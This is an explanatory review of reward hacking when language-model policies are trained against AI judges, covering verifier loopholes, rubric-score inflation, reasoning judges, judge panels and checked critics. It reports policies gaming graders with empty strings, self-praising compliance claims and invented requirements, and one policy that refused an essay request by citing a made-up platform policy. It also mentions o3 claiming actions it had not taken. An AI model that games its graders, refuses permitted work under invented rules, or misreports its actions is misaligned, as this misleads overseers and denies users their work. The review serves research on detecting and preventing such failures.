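Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the first exploitation came at about step 281 / x^1.03, where x is the winner's exposure, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. This would happen if a pattern needed a roughly fixed number of rewards to take hold, and the exploited patterns had received between 234 and 804. In the six two-pattern runs, exploitation began earlier than the formula predicted, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, but always within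 the range the researchers had recorded.

The prediction covers only the first pattern, because exposure describes the policy before training. In the second pair above, "Thought process:" had replaced "{" by step 300. Once most answers in a group are "{", the average answer is accepted about as often as "{" is, so "{" no longer gets much of an advantage. A different answer that the judge accepts more often still gets one, if the policy still writes it.

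Blocking loopholes one at a time may delay exploitation only briefly. In four further runs, a rule rejected one pattern. Exposure correctly identified the first pattern exploited in three of these runs, while the acceptance rate did so in none. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern originally exploited, another replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

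### Why only hard questions led to exploitation

All 12 exploited runs were among the 21 with planted patterns on hard questions, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None of the 12 runs on easy questions ended in exploitation, although the model had learned the same empty answers.

One reason is that GRPO gives a larger advantage to a rarer reward. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard questions and nearly two thirds of the answers to easy ones. An accepted empty answer therefore earned an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard questions as on easy ones.

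A second effect can remove the incentive altogether. An empty answer gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. If the judge accepts a share q₀ of all the policy's answers at the start, the average advantage of an empty answer is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\mathrm{FPR} - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1 - q_0)}}$$

For a string that the judge accepts 61% of the time, this quantity is +0.94 on hard questions with q₀ = 0.22, so training strongly favours the string. On easy questions with q₀ = 0.64, it is −0.06, and the policy does slightly better by attempting the question. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied this quantity by the policy's propensity, the product separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did, mainly because it correctly ranked the easy-question patterns lower.

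Hard questions are also the ones developers most want to train on. However, the hard and easy questions in this comparison came from different mixtures of two collections, so they may have differed in more than difficulty, and the researchers did not repeat the training with questions from one source.

### Why it matters that one string works everywhere

Exposure adds up a pattern's rewards over all questions, which assumes that a reward on one question affects the policy's answers to others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested this assumption with a tiny model of about 100,000 parameters and 64 multiplication problems. On each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer, so the verifier always made the same number of errors.

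Before training, 12.8% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When the verifier accepted each wrong answer on just one problem, training cut that share to 2.5%, because training on the other 63 problems discouraged that answer. When the verifier accepted one wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16.0% and true accuracy at 84.0%, compared with 97.4% in the first case. Results varied too much between runs to show a clear rise in the share, but with a learning rate three times as high, it rose by 60 percentage points, with increases in all ten runs. The pattern disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model's parameters, since a reward on one problem then couldn't affect another.

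A string such as "Thought process:", which a weak judge accepts on most questions, is close to the worst case in this experiment. Li and colleagues also compared fixes to the verifier that removed the same number of errors, and found that true accuracy after training differed by up to 38 points. They recommend fixing the mistakes that the model repeats across questions. The experiment is far too small to estimate how large these effects would be in a real language model.

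### How much of this applies to current models

The exposure results warrant caution, most of all because the researchers had to plant the patterns. None of the three control runs without planted patterns led to exploitation. In a separate check with a judge known to be vulnerable, the untouched policy wrote only 5 such answers out of 76,800. The evidence also comes from a single policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on mathematics questions with whole-number answers. The 12 exploited runs started from only three versions of that policy, so they are not 12 independent confirmations.

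Planting isn't always necessary. The run in which Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem collapsed without it, and so did half of the MATH runs that Gupta and Joshi describe. One possible reason for the difference is that Zhao and colleagues started from a pretrained model, which may stop after an opening phrase more often than the instruction-tuned model that Lyu and colleagues used. Nobody has measured how often the model in the collapsed run does this.

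Newer judges accept far fewer of these strings, but some still have a serious weakness. Lyu and colleagues tested two open models released in 2026, with their written reasoning switched off. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of 471 problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings. They didn't train against it because the exposure would have been too low. Qwen3.6-35B also rejected nearly everything except "{", which it accepted on 84.7% of the problems, even though its prompt left out the question. Its average acceptance rate over the 14 strings was only about 6%. In training against this judge, the policy didn't exploit the weakness when "{" made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples, as predicted, but did at the two higher levels.

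Leading models do well on simple checks. *HandsOnAid* (2026), a study of a first-aid assistant, used DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 as judges, and mixed 45 control answers in with the real ones. Some of the controls sounded clear but were no help, and six contained a dangerous instruction. All four judges scored every control within the expected range and caught all six dangerous instructions. However, the test was lenient in places, since an unhelpful answer could score as high as 3 out of 5 and still pass. Also, no policy was being trained against the judges.

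A strong judge therefore makes a collapse like the one in 2025 less likely, because most of the old strings no longer earn a reward. A collapse can still happen if the judge accepts even one string, the policy writes it often, and honest answers rarely succeed. Larger policies may also find patterns outside the 14 that Lyu and colleagues tested, and testing a judge on known strings can't reveal those.

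## Rubric scores that rise while answers get worse

An answer such as "{" is less likely to get a high score under a rubric, because the judge has to check many separate criteria. Training can still go wrong, and the problem is harder to notice because the answers stay fluent and their rubric scores rise while their quality falls. Either the judge credits criteria that the answers don't meet, or the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) set out to measure these two causes separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

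### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as its judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. All other settings were the same.

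GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 formed a panel that graded answers but never supplied a reward. On answers from the untrained policy, the two training judges compared with the panel's majority verdict as follows, in percentages of all verdicts:

| Judge | Subject | Agrees with panel | Credits what panel rejects | Rejects what panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
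| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

### How much of the new credit is undeserved

When the training reward rises, some of the increase may come from better answers and some from judge errors. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer the same 300 test prompts every 25 steps. They picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

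$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the credit is new, and J is 1 if all three panel judges reject it. If the training judge newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 8 of them, the rate is 40%. A credit that only two panel judges reject doesn't count as rejected, so the measure is conservative.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In weak-judge medical runs with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

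The policy still improved at first under the weak judge. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the training reward kept rising. Once real improvement runs out, more of the new credit is given in error. The exploitation rate therefore describes what the policy gains from further training more than how good its answers are overall.

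As an outside check, GPT-4.1 graded both policies on HealthBench. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and still scored 31.6% at step 450. The paper's text says that the weak-judge policy lost 25% of its gain, but by these scores it lost about 19%.

Another Scale AI team saw a steeper decline. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an independent grader. On the hard part of HealthBench, the score Claude gave the model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it climbed to 72%. On ResearchQA, which tests answers to research questions, the score from Claude fell about 22 points from its peak.

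The panel's judges also disagree with human experts at times. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored about 80, which is similar to the panel. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Some of the credit that the strong judge gave and the panel rejected may therefore have been deserved. The experts labelled answers from older GPT-4 models, not from policies trained to score well with a judge.

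### How judges give undeserved credit

To find out what the judges were getting wrong, the researchers collected 53,447 criteria that a training judge had newly credited but the whole panel had rejected. GPT-5.4 described what the judge had failed to enforce in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The table illustrates two of these kinds with invented answers and a real criterion, which requires the answer to say that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, diluting the blood. The table's other example comes from *MetaRubric*.

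| Error | Share of cases | An answer that a judge might wrongly credit |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion met | 36.0% | Compares plasma with red cells but doesn't mention dilution |
| Unstated content credited | 34.6% | Notes that medical guidelines vary by region, when the criterion requires asking where the patient lives |
| Topic matched instead of claim | 29.4% | Discusses blood changes in pregnancy without comparing plasma and red cells |

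The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The errors arose on their own, unlike the biases that some researchers deliberately build into rubric judges. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, so its descriptions are not an independent check on the panel's verdicts.

*MetaRubric* found that judges often credit an answer for content it no longer contains. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers to remove what a credited criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When the edits removed only generic statements, these rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. Removing the required content thus lowered the rates by 11 and 25 percentage points more than removing generic statements did.

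Policies can also earn credit for answers that include statements about meeting the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that was first trained on answers written to satisfy rubrics and then trained against a judge. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its science answers for remarks about their own correctness, structure or compliance. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with instructions not to credit such claims, the policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

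### Better with the rubric, worse without it

Even a perfect judge can't penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and had the panel compare its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

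| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Quality fell less with a stronger judge. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

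The instructions for grading without a rubric somewhat favoured short answers. Judges had to count false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. An answer with one or two errors was supposed to get about 5 for factual correctness, and one with three or four errors about 3. If 5% of a model's claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims has one error on average, while an answer with 60 claims has three and gets a lower rating, although its claims are just as reliable.

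The reversal was also much milder on HealthBench's prompts. The panel's majority preferred the untrained model on 57% of them, excluding ties, and the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

These figures all come from one company, which trained each configuration once, with policies of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Other teams have since found the same pattern with small policies. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same starting model and medical rubrics with a newer judge. GPT-5.4, given the same instructions for grading without a rubric, preferred the trained policy in 3.1% of comparisons. In science, the trained policy won 38.6% of the time, close to the 37.6% Mahmoud and colleagues reported with their strong judge.

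But whether the answers are worse can depend on the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports comparisons of the trained and untrained models' answers by two judges that saw no rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna did in 94%. In science, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in 1% of the pairs it decided, and GPT did in 90%. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek judged the extra content worth the length. For creative and other writing, both judges nearly always preferred the trained model.

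### Why rubrics favour long answers

In a sample of 12,956 criteria from RubricHub, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for having something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear format. Only 8.6% went to criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because a rubric writer can list what a good answer should contain, but can't list every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

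Because of this imbalance, adding text will probably raise the policy's score. For example, a rubric might have ten equally weighted criteria, nine that require specific content and one that forbids false statements. A short, accurate answer that covers three of the nine content items scores 0.4. A long answer that covers six but makes five false statements scores 0.6, and a sixth false statement would not lower that score.

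The trained policy changed as expected from this incentive. Its medical answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. It met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on the absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer. The policy met 60.4% of these criteria, up from 25.6%.

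When the policy met more presence criteria on a given prompt, its answer tended to be longer (correlation 0.53), with more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with presence scores (−0.01). This suggests that the policy made more errors mainly because it made more claims, though the researchers acknowledge that these are only correlations.

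Ryu and colleagues tested the explanation by combining the standard reward for covering the rubric with a measure of precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, so that an answer had to do well on both. Answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters with the standard reward, but only to 3,533 with the combined reward. GPT-5.4 preferred the policy trained with the combined reward in 68.0% of comparisons, up from 3.1% with the standard reward. Coverage was only slightly lower, at 32.5% instead of 35.7%, and still well above the untrained model's 22.6%.

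Benchmarks that use rubrics can reward length too. HealthBench Professional, a later version of the test, came with a correction for this. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula as

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

where s is the score, ℓ is the answer's length in characters and c sets the size of the penalty. *MeditronFO* (2026), a report on fine-tuned clinical models, uses a penalty of 1.47 points per 500 characters. Its largest model's gain on HealthBench shrank from 10.0 points to 4.6 after the correction. The same penalty would reduce the strong-judge policy's HealthBench gain from about 9.6 points to 5.6, so a real gain remains by this measure.

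### Missing criteria or the way scores add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers another explanation: a weighted sum lets easy criteria make up for a missed vital one. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts, then graded it on HealthBench's detailed criteria and on separate physician criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. One of them required that the answer not bury the referral to a doctor in a long text.

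Before training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the change of about 1.1 points from rewording an answer.

They then trained policies with several versions of the reward:

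| Reward | Physician criteria (%) | Detailed criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, each earning credit only if all its criteria hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One rating for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion for a direct, relevant answer | 34.2 | 33.7 |

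Shorter answers alone barely helped, so length can't be the whole problem. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, which supports the argument about sums. But adding one missing criterion to the ordinary sum recovered 8.2 points, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that rubrics leave out important things. Combining the new criterion with rewritten groups of criteria raised the score to 43.1%, still 11 points below the untrained model. The size of the loss also depends on the grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the scores in the table, but when a model related to the training judge did the grading, the loss from the weighted sum was only 8.2 points.

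### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Grading every criterion with three leading models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign that needs no outside grader, and call it the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable those answers were under the same policy, with and without the rubric in view:

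$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per word-piece. If it is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. As the gap approaches zero, the policy becomes about as likely to write the rubric-guided answers without the rubric as with it.

Guided answers, which the model wrote with the rubric in view, were a stable standard. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model's guided answers 0.75, and guided answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the weak-judge run. Without the rubric, the policy never scored above 0.38 in that run. The model could already meet most of the rubric criteria, and training only had to get it to do so without seeing them.

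In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Measures that both rise for much of training tend to correlate highly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. The gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel score's peak in every run. With the weak judges, the gap then levelled off or widened again, but the training reward did not reveal a problem. Longer answers don't seem to explain the signal, because answers grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing.

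Across the three policy sizes trained with the weak medical judge, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have lost at most 0.13 points on the panel's 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping when the training reward peaked.

The signal can't reveal a bad rubric, because it compares the policy with answers that follow the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when it graded without the rubric.

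## Reasoning judges, panels of judges and judges retrained during training

Developers can try to reduce these failures by having the judge reason before it gives a score, combining several judges, or training the judge on the policy's own answers. Each approach helps in some experiments, but if a policy learns to fool the better judge, the problem can be harder to detect.

### Judges that reason before scoring

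*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that write out their reasoning with judges that give a score straight away. Like Gao and colleagues in their reward-model experiments, the researchers used a large model in place of human graders. This gold judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate it, using about 164,000 of its scores.

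The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning along with its score. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where s is the gold judge's score and ŝ is the smaller judge's. A judge that was off by three points therefore earned 0.89. The researchers used the finished judges to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge graded the policies on 1,000 new requests but never supplied a reward.

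Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking it. Most of these policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but neither the largest judge nor a penalty for drift prevented the fall. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

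When the researchers read the answers, they found that reasoning had not solved the problem, although the scores suggested it had. When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed, a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B refused, saying that platform policy forbade it to write essays. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned what the user had requested. The model used this strategy consistently in the 100 or so answers the researchers inspected.

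The gold judge's instructions already contained rules against manipulation, and adding rules aimed at this trick didn't help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 is the judge for Arena-Hard, where it compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. On the creative writing part, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, between o3 (92.4%) and DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%). It scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts part, and the policies based on other models scored lower on the benchmark.

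Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about the same as o3 on both. It added invented requirements to the user's request and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own, which put the competing answer at a disadvantage.

### Why agreement on a fixed test did not predict this

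Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
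| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, but never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning, but never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |

Training against the judge with the highest agreement produced models that the gold judge rated poorly by the end, while training against one of the judges with the lowest agreement produced models that the gold judge rated highly. The test answers came from ordinary models, as they did for the fine-tuned mathematics verifier that accepted "{", so they would have contained few tricks like the invented usage policy.

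The two judges whose policies kept improving had both learned from the gold judge's reasoning. They may have copied its weaknesses too, so that answers exploiting those weaknesses got high scores from both the training judge and the gold judge. The other judges probably had weaknesses that the gold judge didn't share, so its scores exposed the hacking. If this is right, the policies that seemed to keep improving were also hacking their judges.

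The experiment is therefore poor evidence that reasoning makes a judge harder to fool. It also doesn't settle the disagreement with Huang and colleagues, who recommended verifiers that don't reason, because these judges had no reference answer to check against, as Huang's verifiers did.

### When several judges are better than one

If judges have different weaknesses, a panel should be harder to fool than any one of its members. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right 89.6% of the time with three judges and 98% of the time with nine. If all nine always make the same mistakes, the majority vote is right only 80% of the time.

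Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real panels fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The number of effective votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\varphi}}$$

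where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The average was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges' errors had been independent. The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time, and on two other sets of questions the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with less than one expected pair if their errors had been independent. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and 94%, even when they could use the correct answers.

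Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two answers.

### Using a panel's scores as the reward

When a panel supplies the reward, averaging its scores may also fail to discourage tricks. Suppose one of eight answers fools one of three judges, and all the other scores are zero. The average reward for the trick is 1/3 instead of 1. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the trick still gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had fooled all three judges. Under a majority vote, the trick would get no reward unless it also fooled a second judge.

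In *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), researchers at UC Berkeley trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics, separately with each of five judges. The policy scored 25.7% on HealthBench before training and between 29.6% and 33.9% afterwards, depending only on the judge. Training with the averaged ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 led to a score of 30.7%. DeepSeek, the better of the two judges, led to 33.8% when used alone.

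The researchers then weighted each judge's average rating by 1 / (1 + variance) where they could read its probabilities for each rating from 1 to 5. This favours judges that are more certain. For example, a judge that is certain of a 4 has a weight of 1, and a judge split evenly between 2 and 4 has an average of 3 and a weight of 0.5, so their combined rating is 3.67 instead of the unweighted 3.5. When the judges strongly disagreed on an answer, the researchers also gave it the average reward of the rest of its group, so its advantage was zero and it had no effect on training.

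Dropping the disputed answers, about 5% of the total, raised the Gemini and DeepSeek pair's result from 30.7% to 34.7%. Using both changes with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini gave the best result, 36.4%. However, GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, so the grader wasn't independent. The 34.7% result avoids this problem but is only 0.8 points above the best single judge's result. On GPQA Diamond, which needs no judge, the gain over the best single judge was 0.6 points.

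Dropping disputed answers can only remove tricks that fool some of the judges, because when a trick fools all of them, they agree and the answer keeps its high reward. The refusals in the previous experiment fooled both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, so judges don't have to be closely related to share a weakness.

### Training the judge on the policy's own answers

A judge trained on other models' answers may never have seen the kinds of mistakes a particular policy makes. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, tested a remedy at Meta. They sampled answers from the policy, labelled them with a stronger model or verifier, and used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning judge to match the labels. The judge then compared several of the policy's answers at once and scored them. Judges trained this way produced better policies than judges trained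 on other models' answers. They also did better than larger models that were only prompted, including GPT-OSS-120B. The judge still had to be considerably stronger than the policy. In one set of runs, for example, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy.

This corrects the judge's errors on answers the policy writes at the start. But the judge's training ends before the policy's begins, so it can't correct errors on answers the policy only learns to write later. To correct those, the judge has to keep training while the policy trains, with a reliable source of labels. When Dash and colleagues let a policy judge itself without such labels, it drifted towards approving everything.

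### A critic whose objections are checked

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge and the policy together. The judge, which the paper calls a critic, reads an answer and, instead of scoring it, names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false date in a biography or an input that would break a program. An external validator then checks the claim. If the critic is right, it earns the reward, and otherwise the policy does.

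This makes it unnecessary to check everything in an answer. An answer is fully correct only if it passes every possible check, so it is enough to find the check it is most likely to fail. In symbols, the two models play the game

$$\max_{\text{policy}}\; \min_{\text{critic}}\; \mathbb{E}\,[R(s, a, c)]$$

where R is 1 if answer a to request s passes check c, and 0 if it fails.

For biographies, the validator compared facts with Wikipedia. With an 8-billion-parameter policy writing eight sentences per person, the share of facts that were correct rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks, while a fixed reward model reached only 72.3%. The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with parts of the method changed:

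| Version | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9 |
| Critic and policy trained together | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7 |
| Critic frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5 |
| Validator's verdicts replaced with random ones | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7 |

The policy trained with the frozen critic had a slightly higher share of correct facts, but it wrote fewer correct facts than before training, so it had partly learned to avoid objections by saying less. When the validator's verdicts were random, the policy ended up slightly worse than it started, even though the critic was still being retrained. Retraining therefore kept the critic useful only because the validator's verdicts were reliable. The same Wikipedia check also produced the final scores, so they would miss any errors the validator makes.

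In the programming results, the frozen critic became less useful. At first, 42.3% of the tests it proposed exposed a real bug, but after three rounds only 33.9% did. The critic that kept training stayed above 39%. This had only a small effect on the policy's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The policy solved 92.1% of them with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the updated one, a difference of two problems.

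### How accurate a judge has to be

A validator like this isn't available for every task, so developers often have to decide whether a judge is accurate enough to use without one. Some of the best evidence comes from Aggarwal and colleagues, who trained policies on problems with complicated answers such as matrices and piecewise functions. To compare verifiers, they built Principia VerifyBench, a set of 168 answers that people had labelled as matching the reference or not. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with three of the verifiers and averaged its scores on eight tests:

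| Verifier | Agreement with people on VerifyBench (%) | After training on complicated answers (%) | After training on DeepScaleR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Math-Verify, a rule checker | 6.0 | 16.3 | 28.7 |
| General-Verifier | 82.7 | 9.5 | 29.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2 | 31.8 | 30.5 |

The rule checker's 6.0% is misleading because VerifyBench contains only answers on which this checker and o3 disagreed. These are hard cases, and all the verifiers would probably agree with people more often on ordinary answers.

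General-Verifier agreed with people on most of these hard cases, but training with it left the policy worse than before. On the two AIME tests, the policy's accuracy fell from over 10% to about 1%. The published precision and recall imply that General-Verifier and GPT-OSS-120B each accepted 69 correct answers, but that General-Verifier also accepted 14 wrong ones and GPT-OSS-120B only two. Random errors at General-Verifier's rate should still have left a useful training signal, so the policy may have found a pattern in the errors. The paper doesn't report what the policy's answers looked like.

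These results don't establish a minimum accuracy. The researchers trained no policies with verifiers between 83% and 95% accurate, and General-Verifier was good enough for DeepScaleR, whose answers are mostly numbers. Gupta and Joshi conclude that accuracy on a fixed test predicts only roughly whether training will help. In one study they cite, replacing a verifier with a far more accurate one improved the policy by only 0.8 points. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, suggests measuring a verifier by how much a policy improves when trained with it.

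### Where judges have held up

In some experiments, a judge without a reference answer worked about as well as an exact check. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-7B as both policy and judge, but kept the judge's weights fixed. One task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The judge saw only the final expression, so the policy couldn't influence it with explanations.

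The researchers tried four sets of instructions for the judge. The policy learned to exploit the three less explicit ones. With the most explicit one, the policy improved by about 20%, as much as it did with an exact check. But the researchers could tell which instructions were safe only because they had an exact check, which developers who need a judge often lack.

They also trained policies to solve integrals. With the same small model as judge, the policy kept improving even though the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of correct ones. A stronger judge, GPT-4o, was harder to exploit and less sensitive to the wording of its instructions. With GPT-4o as judge, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from 50% to 67% on problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. GPT-4o itself scored 42%, so a judge doesn't have to be better at a task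 than the policy it trains. Scores were still rising when the researchers stopped the run because of its cost.

Countdown and integration problems suit a judge unusually well because their answers are much easier to check than to find. A judge can check a Countdown solution with simple arithmetic and an integral by differentiating it, but it has no similar shortcut for judging an essay.

The results for GPT-OSS-120B suggest that the task can matter as much as the judge. When it graded answers against a reference answer, training more than doubled the policy's average score on the mathematics and science tests. As the strong judge in the rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, it gave far less undeserved credit than GPT-4o-mini. But in the Berkeley experiments, training with it as the judge raised the share of the policy's answers that were at least 4,000 characters long from 4% to 97%.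 When it had only general grading instructions, it gave high scores to policies that refused to do the task.

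## Invented facts and invented actions

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, made up facts about people more often than o1, the company's earlier reasoning model. It also sometimes claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. Nathan Lambert suggested that soft verifiers might be the cause. But an exact check can also teach a model to make things up, because it gives no credit for admitting ignorance.

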